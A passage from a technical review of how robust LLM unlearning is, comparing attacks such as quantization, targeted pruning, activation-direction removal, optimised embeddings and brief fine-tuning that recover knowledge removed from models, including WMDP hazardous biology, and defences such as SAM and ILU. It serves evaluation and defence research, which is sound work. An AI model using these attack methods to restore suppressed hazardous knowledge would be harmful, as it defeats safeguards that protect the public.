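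Several newer methods held up better. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, redirect the model's activations on forgotten questions towards a region where it normally declines to answer. Their method makes large changes to one matrix in each of a few layers, so they expected it to survive rounding. They tested it on invented contracts between companies and measured word overlap with the forgotten answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight bits had no effect. Four bits had different effects on different models:

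| Model | Before rounding | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.007 | 0.167 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.012 | 0.000 |

Shen and colleagues call the rise on Llama marginal and say the model remained unusable on the forgotten contracts. That seems fair, but without a quantized model that was never trained on the contracts for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the 0.167 was chance overlap. The fall on Qwen is also ambiguous, because quantization may have made that model worse at answering any question.

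Sondej and colleagues tested whether quantization restores knowledge removed by RepSelect, an unlearning method that confines its changes to directions specific to the forget set. They also quantized the original model for comparison. Using WMDP's biology material, they measured the average probability that each model gave to the tokens of the correct answer. Rounding to four bits lowered this probability only from 16.0% to 14.7% in the original model, so it did little general damage. The RepSelect model went from 2.0% to 1.9% at four bits and stayed at 2.0% at eight. An NPO model also changed little, from 13.7% to 14.0%, but it had forgotten very little before quantization, because every method had to stop before it disturbed the model's general predictions too much.

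This is good evidence for RepSelect, though there is more than one way to quantize a model to 4 bits. Sondej and colleagues used a format with a separate scale for each block of 64 weights, so one unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser only in its own block. This changes the weights less than using a single scale for a whole layer would.

In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score on questions about MUSE's forgotten news articles by 9.43 points to 28.80, but lowered the score for the novels by 5.42 points to 25.48. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at four or eight bits on MUSE or WMDP, though its models lost some utility at four bits.

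### Pruning weights and removing directions

Quantizing a model to make it smaller can accidentally undo unlearning. Pruning might do the same, since people also shrink models by deleting weights, usually the ones that matter least. A pruning attack, however, deliberately uses data to choose weights whose removal should undo unlearning. Removing a chosen direction from a model's activations is also deliberate.

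Łucki and colleagues tried both attacks on the same RMU, NPO and DPO models as in their fine-tuning tests. For pruning, they estimated how much each weight mattered on the WMDP forget set and on MMLU. They then zeroed the weights that mattered only for the forget set, which made up 0.9% of the weights for RMU, 2.0% for NPO and 2.4% for DPO.

Pruning raised the score, so the deleted weights were probably ones that unlearning relied on to suppress the answers. Łucki and colleagues describe them instead as weights that store hazardous knowledge, but deleting stored knowledge should lower the score. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the same attack as targeting neurons that contribute only to unlearning. Its version uses Wikipedia text instead of MMLU to find the weights to keep.

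Direction removal starts from the idea that unlearning shifts the activations on forget-set text in a consistent direction. The attacker runs the same forget-set questions through the original and unlearned models, averages the activations h at each layer l, and takes the difference. During use, the attack subtracts whatever part of the activations lies along that direction:

$$d_l = \frac{\bar h_l^{\,\text{unlearned}} - \bar h_l^{\,\text{original}}}{\big\|\bar h_l^{\,\text{unlearned}} - \bar h_l^{\,\text{original}}\big\|}, \qquad h_l' = h_l - (d_l^\top h_l)\,d_l$$

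The table gives accuracy on the biology questions, with MMLU accuracy in parentheses. The original model scored 64.4 (58.1).

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 (57.1) | 29.5 (52.1) | 27.9 (49.7) |
| Pruning | 54.0 (56.5) | 40.4 (50.0) | 50.4 (50.4) |
| Direction removal | 64.7 (57.3) | 45.1 (45.6) | 50.7 (46.7) |

Both attacks only remove something from the model's computation, so the model is unlikely to have learned specialised biology from them. Direction removal restored everything the RMU model had lost. RMU is an easy target because it pushes the activations on all forget-set text towards the same random vector, which is the kind of shift that direction removal is designed to find. Dang and colleagues studied related methods and report that both attacks often restored accuracy to near its original level.

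An attacker who has the original model has little reason to attack the unlearned one. Łucki and colleagues therefore also developed a version that works without the original. Even so, the attack seems most useful to developers and evaluators, who normally have both models and want to know whether the unlearned model still has the knowledge.

The NPO model recovered much less, and removing the directions lowered its MMLU score by more than six points. It is more likely that NPO's suppression doesn't lie along one direction per layer than that NPO removed more of the knowledge, because the same model recovered fully after fine-tuning on a thousand general biology papers. Failure to recover knowledge by removing directions therefore rules out only suppression along one direction per layer. If pruning fails, the suppression may just be spread over many weights, or over weights that the model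 needs for other things.

Reading activations without changing them reveals even less. Łucki and colleagues also used the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into scores for the next token. Its answers for the RMU model were correct on at most 31.8% of the biology questions, although removing a direction from the same model's activations restored full accuracy.

Shen and colleagues tried to reverse their own method, LUNAR, by subtracting the exact vector it trains the model to add. On Llama and Gemma this recovered nothing, and on Qwen the overlap score rose from 0.012 to 0.160. They suggest that training never moves the activations exactly to their target, so subtracting the vector doesn't return them to where they started. They also tried skipping the edited layers, which gave scores between 0.115 and 0.150 on the three models. Much of this overlap came from single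 matching words and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Skipping a layer also removes anything else that layer does, so this attack might fail even if the rest of the model still held the answers.

### Optimised changes to embeddings and activations

Pruning and direction removal calculate a change once, whereas other attacks search for one by gradient descent. For example, Schwinn and colleagues' attack learns input embeddings this way, and needs a set of questions and a target opening for each reply.

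They tested it on Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model, using 55 questions with short answers. GPT-4 wrote the target openings, and the researchers checked by hand that none of them gave away the answer. The original model answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, and the unlearned model answered 3.6% (2 questions). The attack raised the unlearned model's score to as much as 25.5% (14 questions).

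Schwinn and colleagues count a question as recovered if the right answer appears in any reply collected during the attack, arguing that sensitive information should stay hidden however many times someone asks. They also found that an attacker can recover a surprising amount without changing the model or the prompt, by sampling 100 replies to each question from the model's likelier tokens. Combining this sampling with the embedding attack raised the share of questions recovered to 38.2%. That is higher than the original model's score, probably because of the number of attempts rather than extra knowledge. An evaluator could correct for this by giving the same number of tries to the original model and to one that never learned the material.

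A successful attack of this kind can also be misleading, because the search itself may supply information, as in Chen and colleagues' test with random characters. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the same objection to optimised text, such as the 100-token prefix that Łucki and colleagues found, which raised the RMU model's score on the biology questions to nearly 55%. Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on only six questions, so it seems unlikely to contain the answers to more than a thousand. To be sure, one would have to run the same search on a model that never learned the material.

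An attacker can also change the hidden activations directly. For a question x and a target reply y, the attack looks for a disturbance δ that makes the reply as likely as possible when added to the activations at some layer:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \; -\log p_\theta\big(y \mid x,\; h_l + \delta\big)$$

If the limit ε is too loose, the attack can overwrite the activations and force out almost any reply, including one the model never learned. The attack may fail under too tight a limit, even though the answer is still in the weights. It may also fail if it uses the wrong layer, stops the search too early, or aims at an opening that doesn't lead to the answer.

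Fan and colleagues credit attacks of this kind partly to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), who also turned them into a defence called latent adversarial training. This method disturbs the activations during unlearning to train the model not to output the knowledge even under attack. Zhang and colleagues combined it with RMU and rounded the resulting model's weights to four bits. Rounding raised the verbatim score on the Harry Potter novels from 11.7 to 43.0, compared with 14.2 to 50.5 for RMU alone.

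## Does resistance to one attack predict resistance to another?

An evaluator has time for only a few attacks, but an attacker may choose any of them, including ones not yet invented. It would therefore help if a model that withstood one attack could be expected to withstand the rest. Two large comparisons seem to disagree about whether it can. Che and colleagues report that a model's levels of resistance to different attacks are closely related, and that fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do. Fan and colleagues report that a method can do well against one kind of fine-tuning and badly against another.

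### Sixty-five models and eleven attacks

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology material as the forget set. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each method's training and added one released by the developers of a method called TAR, for a total of 65 models. These ranged from models that had barely begun to forget to models that had forgotten as much as their method could achieve.

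Five of the attacks work at the input level, by adding text meant to help with any question. One uses a handwritten introduction. GCG, AutoPrompt and BEAST search automatically for useful strings of tokens, and in PAIR a second language model proposes a string and keeps revising it. Of the six model-level attacks, two change embeddings or hidden activations, one prunes the 15% of weights that matter least, and three fine-tune the model. Che and colleagues call the fine-tuning run on Wikipedia articles benign and the two on biology papers adversarial.

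To compare methods fairly, they needed a measure that penalises a model for losing its general abilities:

$$\text{unlearning score} = \frac{(\text{drop in WMDP accuracy}) - (\text{drop in utility})}{\text{original WMDP accuracy} - 0.25}$$

Half of the utility measure here comes from two multiple-choice exams and half from MT-Bench, a test of long written answers. A perfect method would score 1, and the original model scores 0 by definition. RMU, for example, lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and utility by 0.06, so its score is 0.38/0.45, or 0.84.

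The table gives WMDP accuracy for each method's best version by this measure. Guessing gives 0.25.

| Method | Before attack | Best input-level attack | Best model-level attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
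| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Under prompt attacks alone, most of these models appear to have lost most of the knowledge. ELM, which trains a model to write like someone who doesn't know the subject, scored 0.38 under the best prompt attack. Under the best model-level attack it scored 0.71, the same as the original model. RMU's scores were 0.34 and 0.57.

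The original model is a useful control because it had forgotten nothing. The best prompt still raised its score by five points, so a rise of one or two points in an unlearned model is weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

The methods also rank differently under the two kinds of attack. Gradient difference has the lowest score of the eight under prompts and the second highest under model-level attacks. RMU has the third highest under prompts and the second lowest under model-level attacks. Across all eight, the rank correlation between the two columns is about −0.15, or practically none, although eight methods are too few to measure it well.

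Fine-tuning was the most effective attack, raising accuracy by more than 30 percentage points for every method except TAR, whose model had lost much of its general ability. Che and colleagues describe all their fine-tuning runs as taking at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings also includes runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples. The strongest evidence comes from the shortest run, in which a single training step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One step could hardly have taught the models specialised biology, so most of the knowledge they regained must have been there already.

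These runs also used little compute. They took between one and 50 training steps, whereas each gradient-guided search for a prompt ran text through the model at least 2,560 times.

### How many kinds of resistance are there?

Che and colleagues put the results in a grid of 65 models by 11 attacks, where each entry is the rise in WMDP accuracy that the attack produced. Describing how a model responds to the attacks would take only one number if resistance were a single quality, but eleven if the attacks were unrelated.

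Principal component analysis tests for something in between. It looks for a few typical patterns of response and describes each model as a mixture of them. Leaving aside the weighting, the approximation is

$$A_{ij} \;\approx\; \bar{A}_j + \sum_{k=1}^{3} c_{ik}\, v_{kj}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the rise for model i under attack j, and $\bar{A}_j$ is the average rise under that attack. Each $v_k$ is a pattern across the eleven attacks, and $c_{ik}$ is the amount of that pattern in model i. Models with a higher unlearning score counted for more. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation.

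Che and colleagues take this simplification as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, but some of it comes from the choice of attacks. The success rates of the five prompt attacks correlate with one another at between 0.78 and 0.97, so these five columns contain little more information than one. Che and colleagues also don't mention rescaling the columns. If they didn't rescale them, the fine-tuning attacks, which produced the largest rises, would dominate the total variation, and three patterns could account for 89% of it while describing the smaller effects of prompts rather poorly. A model saved early in unlearning also had little to regain under any attack, which makes the attacks look more alike.

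The analysis found three patterns rather than one. The first separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine, so even in this analysis resistance to prompts differs from resistance to relearning. A second analysis grouped the attacks by how closely their success rates correlated, and it placed pruning and benign fine-tuning with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The adversarial fine-tuning runs differed considerably even from one another.

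### Estimating the worst prompt

Model-level attacks can help the developer of a closed model judge the danger from prompts it hasn't tried. They can do this in two ways, and different attacks work well for each.

Pruning, benign fine-tuning, and attacks on embeddings and hidden activations tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks, which makes them useful as predictors. Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the best prompt attack on each model from small sets of other attacks. To simulate the arrival of a new unlearning method, they held out all the models made by one method at a time. With four predictors, allowing model-level attacks into the set improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. It did not consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack's success, probably because prompt attacks are so similar to one another.

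Adversarial fine-tuning works better as an upper bound on the success of prompt attacks. The more successful of the two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models. For a stricter test, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a prompt attack that they kept secret from the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

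As a rule of thumb, if brief fine-tuning recovers little of the unlearned knowledge, prompts will probably recover little too. But prompts may still recover little when fine-tuning recovers a lot, because fine-tuning often recovers far more than prompts do, as it did for ELM.

The rule describes what happened with these models and these attacks, and it isn't guaranteed to hold for others. A guarantee would have to cover the best possible prompt, but the experiment could compare fine-tuning only with the best prompt anyone found. The secret attack broke the rule on five models, or about 8% of them. The 65 models are also far from independent, since nearly all of them come from eight training runs on a single base model. Che and colleagues say they use their p-values only for intuition, not as formal tests.

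They repeated the comparison for refusal on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of which developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again beat the five prompt attacks in eight of nine cases, but it generally did not beat Cascade, a commercial attack that works through a conversation of several turns. Refusing is different from forgetting, so this isn't a direct counterexample, but a ceiling measured against one-message prompts may well be too low for a conversation.

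The results also carry over less well to a new test than to a new attack. The UK institute has its own evaluation of biological knowledge. After Che and colleagues controlled for a model's ordinary WMDP accuracy, the rise in that accuracy under attack mostly did little to predict the model's score on the institute's evaluation.

More recent work supports the general pattern that few attacks do more damage than direct fine-tuning. Sondej and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B against quantization, benign relearning and an adaptive attack that removed the 512 strongest directions from its own training updates. For every method, ordinary fine-tuning on material from the forgotten subject did at least as much damage as any of these attacks. The most damaging form of fine-tuning can still vary between models. Hossain and colleagues tuned nine attacks separately for each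 of 21 models trained to varying degrees to refuse harmful requests, and one form of fine-tuning was the most damaging for 14 of them.

### When the ranking reverses

Fan and colleagues used the same base model and forgotten subject, but tested which of twelve unlearning methods best resist each attack. They compared in-domain relearning, on the forget set itself, with their longer out-of-domain runs on school mathematics, film reviews and sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, all at the same learning rate.

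Relearning usually did more damage to unlearning than out-of-domain fine-tuning did. Among methods with no special protection, those that push the model's predictions away from the old answers, such as NPO, generally resisted relearning better than those that scramble its activations, such as RMU. But when measured by multiple-choice accuracy, RMU resisted out-of-domain fine-tuning better than NPO. The refusal-based method DPO also did well against out-of-domain fine-tuning, but did not consistently resist relearning.

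Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model from a different developer, to check that the reversal wasn't specific to one model. The table gives WMDP accuracy, so a higher number means more of the forgotten knowledge came back.

| Attack | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Relearning on the forget set | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on school mathematics | 0.60 | 0.32 |
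| Fine-tuning on sentence pairs (MNLI) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on film reviews | 0.53 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who tested only relearning would choose NPO, and one who tested only out-of-domain fine-tuning would choose RMU by a wide margin.

For a model unlearned with NPO, training on MNLI, a dataset of pairs of everyday sentences, restored as much biology knowledge as training on the biology itself. The model can't have learned the answers from MNLI, so they were still in its weights.

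The difference may come from how much each method damaged the model's other abilities. Before any attack, the RMU model scored 0.90 on the school mathematics test and the NPO model scored 0.00. Training on mathematics therefore had little to repair in the RMU model but a lot in the NPO model, where it probably also reversed part of the unlearning. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for Dang and colleagues' results, that training on harmless text restores more forgotten knowledge the more unlearning changed how the model handles that text. It would also explain why an RMU model that still withholds the forgotten knowledge after training on mathematics can recover it after training on a few general biology papers. This is still a conjecture, because the comparison covers only two methods on Qwen.

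Fan and colleagues also attacked the models through the prompt, using an improved version of GCG. Unlearning methods that resisted these prompts also tended to resist relearning, but resistance to the prompts was less closely linked to resistance to out-of-domain fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because prompt attacks and relearning both search for the worst case and use material from the forgotten subject, while fine-tuning on mathematics problems does neither.

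Some of the agreement between the two kinds of resistance may also come from damage to the models. Fan and colleagues note that methods like NPO may resist prompts partly because they leave the model less able to generate text at all.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers mostly answer different questions. Che and colleagues' strongest result concerns how much an attack recovers, and it is that adversarial fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as a prompt does. Fan and colleagues' result concerns how models rank. Even if fine-tuning recovers at least as much as a prompt from every model, the models can rank differently under the two attacks. In Che and colleagues' own figures, RMU is near the bottom of one ranking and near the top of the other.

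Che and colleagues also did not test NPO or any of its variants, so their results could not have included the sharpest reversal that Fan and colleagues found.

The one real disagreement is over harmless fine-tuning, which was among the better predictors of prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' experiments but a worse predictor than relearning in Fan and colleagues' experiments. The two teams meant different things by harmless fine-tuning. Che and colleagues trained only a small adapter on at most 400 Wikipedia passages, and Wikipedia text had also served as the retain set during unlearning. Fan and colleagues used 8,000 examples of quite different tasks. One team also compared many stages of the same training runs, while the other compared finished models. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and nobody has varied them one at a time.

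Fan and colleagues criticise the earlier study for relying on multiple-choice accuracy. This is a fair criticism of how forgetting is measured in general, but it doesn't settle the question, because their own comparison of prompts with fine-tuning also uses multiple-choice accuracy.

Differences in the settings of a single attack can also look like differences between methods. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the settings of a relearning attack. With one common optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, the attack recovered nothing from any model, so an evaluator who tried only that optimizer would have declared every method robust. Another optimizer ruined all the models' general abilities. After excluding settings like these, eight variants remained, and the same unlearning method came out best in every one. Results can therefore carry over well between versions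 of one attack, provided that the attack works.

### Forgetting faces

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on a model that reads images as well as text. They used thirteen unlearning methods to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three public figures while still recognising seven others, then tried three attacks.

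The in-context attack adds a vague hint to the question. For Alex Ferguson, the hint is that he is a veteran football coach who has led competitive teams. The in-distribution attack trains the model again on some of the forgotten photographs. The out-of-distribution attack trains it on images from PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches unrelated to the ten people.

The table shows how often the model named the forgotten people when asked who was in a picture. The last column gives the same figure, before any attack, for the people it was meant to still recognize. RAZOR and HFRU change the part of the model that processes images, and MMUnlearner and SLUG change selected weights. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the words it should forget.

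| Method | Before attack | With a hint | After relearning on 10% of the forget set | After 200 unrelated images | Retained people, before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3% | 89.7% | not tested | not tested | 81.1% |
| NPO | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| RMU | 46.0% | 79.3% | 92.3% | 71.0% | 40.6% |
| UNDIAL | 0.3% | 1.0% | 19.3% | 27.3% | 2.7% |
| RAZOR | 6.0% | 15.0% | 90.0% | 13.7% | 40.3% |
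| HFRU | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 99.1% |
| MMUnlearner | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 86.9% |
| SLUG | 4.3% | 32.7% | 96.7% | 11.3% | 21.3% |

For all thirteen methods, relearning on a tenth of the forget set revealed at least as much as the hint did, though sometimes both revealed nothing. This fits Che and colleagues' upper bound. Resistance to relearning predicted resistance to the hint much better than the reverse. The hint had little effect on UNDIAL, for example, but relearning revealed 19.3%.

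Relearning had an unfair advantage here because its training answers came from the original model and so usually included the missing names. With only three people to learn, the attack may have taught some of those names again. Lin and colleagues had no model trained without data on the three people, so they couldn't measure how much it had retaught. The hint also had an advantage, because it helped the original model too, but RMU's gain of 33 points is much larger than the original model's 12.

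In Lin and colleagues' complete results, training on 200 out-of-distribution images restored some of what the models had forgotten. Their conclusion that such training mainly harms what the model should keep, and doesn't restore what it forgot, is reasonable only for the longer runs. After 200 images, RMU went from naming the forgotten people in 46% of pictures to 71%, and from 2% to 77.7% when the question was worded differently. UNDIAL's recognition of the retained people rose from 2.7% to 97.1%, and it also recognised some of the forgotten people again. After 1,000 images, UNDIAL had lost most of both again. An evaluator who tested only the longest run would have seen forgetting that looked almost perfect in a model that could no longer recognise most of the people it was meant to keep.

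NPO and MMUnlearner both look nearly immune in the table, but MMUnlearner's resistance is more meaningful because it still named most of the retained people. The NPO model could name hardly anyone even before the attack. However, when asked whether the person in the picture was the named public figure, MMUnlearner answered yes for 41% of the forgotten photographs before any attack. The test included no wrong names, so we can't tell how much of this was recognition and how much was a tendency to answer yes.

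Damage is an even bigger problem when researchers combine many attacks into one score. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on a different benchmark for models that read images. It scored each method from 0 to 1 for resistance to model-level attacks, input-level attacks and membership inference, which tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Gradient ascent did best by far on the first two, with 0.996 and 0.971, but it reduced the model's utility from 0.421 to 0.066. Gradient difference came second on the same two and had the second-lowest score on membership inference.

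The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the two reference models scored nearly the same against model-level attacks. A model that had never seen the forget set scored 0.839, and the model that had learned it and never gone through unlearning scored 0.835.

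## Why can small weight changes undo forgetting?

A few steps of fine-tuning barely change an unlearned model's weights but often restore what it had lost. Some reasons, described earlier, are that unlearning may suppress a stock phrase but leave the name after it intact, and that rounding can return weights to their old values. Researchers have also proposed three more general explanations and built an unlearning method on each.

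A formula helps to compare them. Let θ be the unlearned weights and δ the change an attack makes to them. Unlearning lowers the forget loss, so an attack succeeds by raising it again. For a small δ, the rise is roughly

$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta)-\ell_f(\theta)\;\approx\; g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where g is the slope of the forget loss at θ and H is its curvature. According to the sharpness explanation, the slope and curvature are large, so almost any well-aimed change does damage. The invariance explanation concerns ordinary fine-tuning: unlearning took no account of later training, so later training pushes δ in a harmful direction. The shared-directions explanation is that unlearning and relearning both change the weights along the same few directions, so an attacker's δ lines up with the edit it needs to reverse. All three could be true of the same model.

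### Sharpness

Two unlearned models can have the same forget loss but differ in how fast it rises as the weights change. If it rises quickly, a small weight change is enough for an attack to succeed. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) defines the smallest such change as the model's "relearn margin".

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, try to widen this margin with sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, a technique that other researchers developed to help models generalize to new data. Instead of minimizing the forget loss at the current weights, they minimize the worst forget loss within a distance ρ of them:

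$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Every update has two steps. The algorithm first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, which imitates a relearning attack:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2}$$

It then computes the gradient of the forget loss at these displaced weights and uses it to update the original weights. To a first approximation, this is the same as minimizing $\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$, the ordinary forget loss plus a penalty for steepness.

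Fan, Jia and colleagues tested the idea on Zephyr-7B and WMDP's biology questions. They retrained the unlearned models on small random samples of the forget set and averaged the results over five runs. Besides SAM, they tried randomized smoothing, which averages the forget loss over random changes to the weights, and a gradient penalty, which adds the steepness term directly. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, converted from the paper's scores. Random guessing would score about 25%, and Zephyr-7B scored about 64% before unlearning.

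| Relearning data | NPO | With SAM | With randomized smoothing | With gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 27% |
| 20 samples, one epoch | 43% | 30% | 35% | 39% |
| 40 samples, one epoch | 61% | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| 60 samples, one epoch | 63% | 55% | 59% | 57% |
| 20 samples, three epochs | 63% | 41% | 58% | 57% |

SAM helped most when the attacker had little data. With 60 samples, the SAM model regained about three quarters of what it had lost, and the plain NPO model regained nearly everything.

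The gradient penalty did much worse than SAM after three epochs, although it penalizes the same steepness that SAM approximately penalizes. Either the approximation leaves out something important, or one of the methods was better tuned. The experiments set ρ to 0.01. Fan, Jia and colleagues found that 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning.

A ρ of 0.01 is tiny compared with the distance a real attack moves the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, changes nearly every weight by about the learning rate in its first step. At a learning rate of 0.00002, that step would move a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 1.7, or 170 times ρ. SAM moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss most steeply, so it raises the loss more than an Adam step of the same length. Still, an attack using Adam would leave the region covered by the training objective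 almost at once, and any protection after that depends on the loss staying flat further out than training required. *SAUL* (2026), which applies the sharpness-aware idea to both the forget loss and the retain loss, warns that robustness to weight perturbations does not by itself imply resistance to recovery attacks.

The direct evidence for sharpness comes from plots of the loss surface. Fan, Jia and colleagues shifted each unlearned model's weights along two random directions and plotted its prediction loss on the forget set. The surface was sharp around the plain NPO model and much smoother around the models trained with SAM or the other smoothing methods. In a later benchmark, Fan and colleagues plotted two more models. RMU with latent adversarial training had an irregular surface and resisted attacks no more consistently than plain RMU. TAR had a smoother surface and resisted attacks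 better.

In the handful of models plotted, the smoother ones are also more robust. But the plots follow random directions, so they do not show the slope in the direction of an attack. In a space with seven billion dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to any particular attack.

SAM also reduced recovery after training on news classification, school mathematics and film reviews, although its objective uses only the forget loss. It protected RMU less well than it protected NPO. Fan, Jia and colleagues attribute this to RMU updating only three layers, while an attacker can change every layer.

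The protected models had also lost general ability. NPO alone badly damaged Zephyr-7B, lowering its MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 44%, and adding SAM lowered it only two more points, to 42%. On the Harry Potter part of MUSE, Yan and colleagues found that the utility of NPO with SAM fell to nearly zero as unlearning continued.

### Invariance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, start from ordinary users instead of attackers. Unlearning normally stops without any check on what later fine-tuning would do. Wang and colleagues borrow a remedy from invariant risk minimization, a technique that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 for training one model to work well across several environments without readjustment. Here, each fine-tuning task is an environment. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning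 or ILU, adds a penalty to the usual unlearning objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w}\,\ell(w\circ\theta;\mathcal{D})\big|_{w=1}\Big\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual combination of forget and retain losses. $\mathcal{D}$ is a fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set, by default the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The number w is a dummy multiplier, fixed at 1. If a slightly different w would lower the loss on the mathematics problems, fine-tuning on them would still change the model, and the penalty is positive.

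This is a surprisingly narrow test. In the original technique, w multiplies the model's output scores. If $z_j$ is the score of token j, $p_j$ its probability and y the token that actually comes next, the derivative for one prediction is

$$\sum_j p_j z_j - z_y$$

This is the model's average score, weighted by its own probabilities, minus the score of the correct token. It averages zero over a text when the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident. The penalty measures only this one property of the output, while fine-tuning can change billions of weights, and it's not obvious that satisfying the penalty should keep them from moving.

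Wang and colleagues tested ILU by fine-tuning unlearned Zephyr-7B models on six tasks until performance on each stopped improving. Only the mathematics task had been used in unlearning. The other five were classifying news, judging film reviews, resolving pronouns, comparing sentence pairs and detecting paraphrases. To test relearning, they trained the models on 60 forget-set samples for one epoch, and they included SAM in that comparison. The table again gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The fine-tuning column averages accuracy over the six tasks and three points during each run.

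| Method | Before attack | After fine-tuning on other tasks | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 44% | not reported | 46% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| RMU | 32% | 58% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | not reported | 40% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 35% | 46% |

The RMU result is strong because plain RMU lost most of its forgetting on every task, while RMU with ILU kept nearly all of it, including on the five tasks not used in its training. The models with and without ILU learned the new tasks about equally well, so the penalty had not simply made the weights harder to train. The gain for NPO is less impressive than it looks, because before fine-tuning the ILU version was already four points lower and the plain version had forgotten relatively little.

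Plain RMU did far worse here than in Fan and colleagues' benchmark, where a different model unlearned with RMU stayed at 32% after training on school mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained for 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, while Wang and colleagues trained until convergence and tried rates up to 0.0001. The shorter fine-tuning test may have made RMU look safer than it is.

Using three fine-tuning tasks as environments for ILU worked about as well as using mathematics alone, and using the forget set worked less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that with the forget set, the two parts of the objective conflict, because the penalty may push the model towards good predictions on the text it is supposed to forget.

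To explain why ILU works, the ILU paper compares directions of movement in weight space using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The paper compares each unlearning step first with the weight change from fine-tuning the original model, then with the weight change from fine-tuning the unlearned model.

| Comparison | NPO | NPO with ILU |
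|---|---|---|
| Unlearning and fine-tuning the original model | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| Unlearning and fine-tuning the unlearned model | −0.41 | 0.09 |

Fine-tuning the plain NPO model partly reversed the weight change from unlearning. With ILU, fine-tuning changed the weights in a direction almost at right angles to the unlearning change, so the model could learn the new task without reversing that change. This fits the invariance explanation well, but Wang and colleagues only measured the angles afterwards. They did not vary the angle while holding everything else fixed, so whatever made the model robust might also have changed the angle.

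ILU also did well on the news part of MUSE. After fine-tuning on pronoun problems, the NPO model's score for reproducing forgotten articles rose from 2.53 to 57.27, close to the original model's 58.40, while the ILU model scored zero. The ILU model scored 48.68 on questions about the articles, against 64.96 for NPO, so the evidence that it lost their content is weaker. The zero for reproducing the articles is also a little suspicious, because a model that had never seen MUSE's novels still scored 14.3 on them.

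### Shared directions

The shared-directions explanation begins with the way training changes a layer. Each token contributes the product of two vectors, the activations **a** that enter the layer and the gradient **g** at its output, and the change to the layer's weights is proportional to the sum:

$$\Delta W=\sum_t \mathbf{g}_t\,\mathbf{a}_t^\top$$

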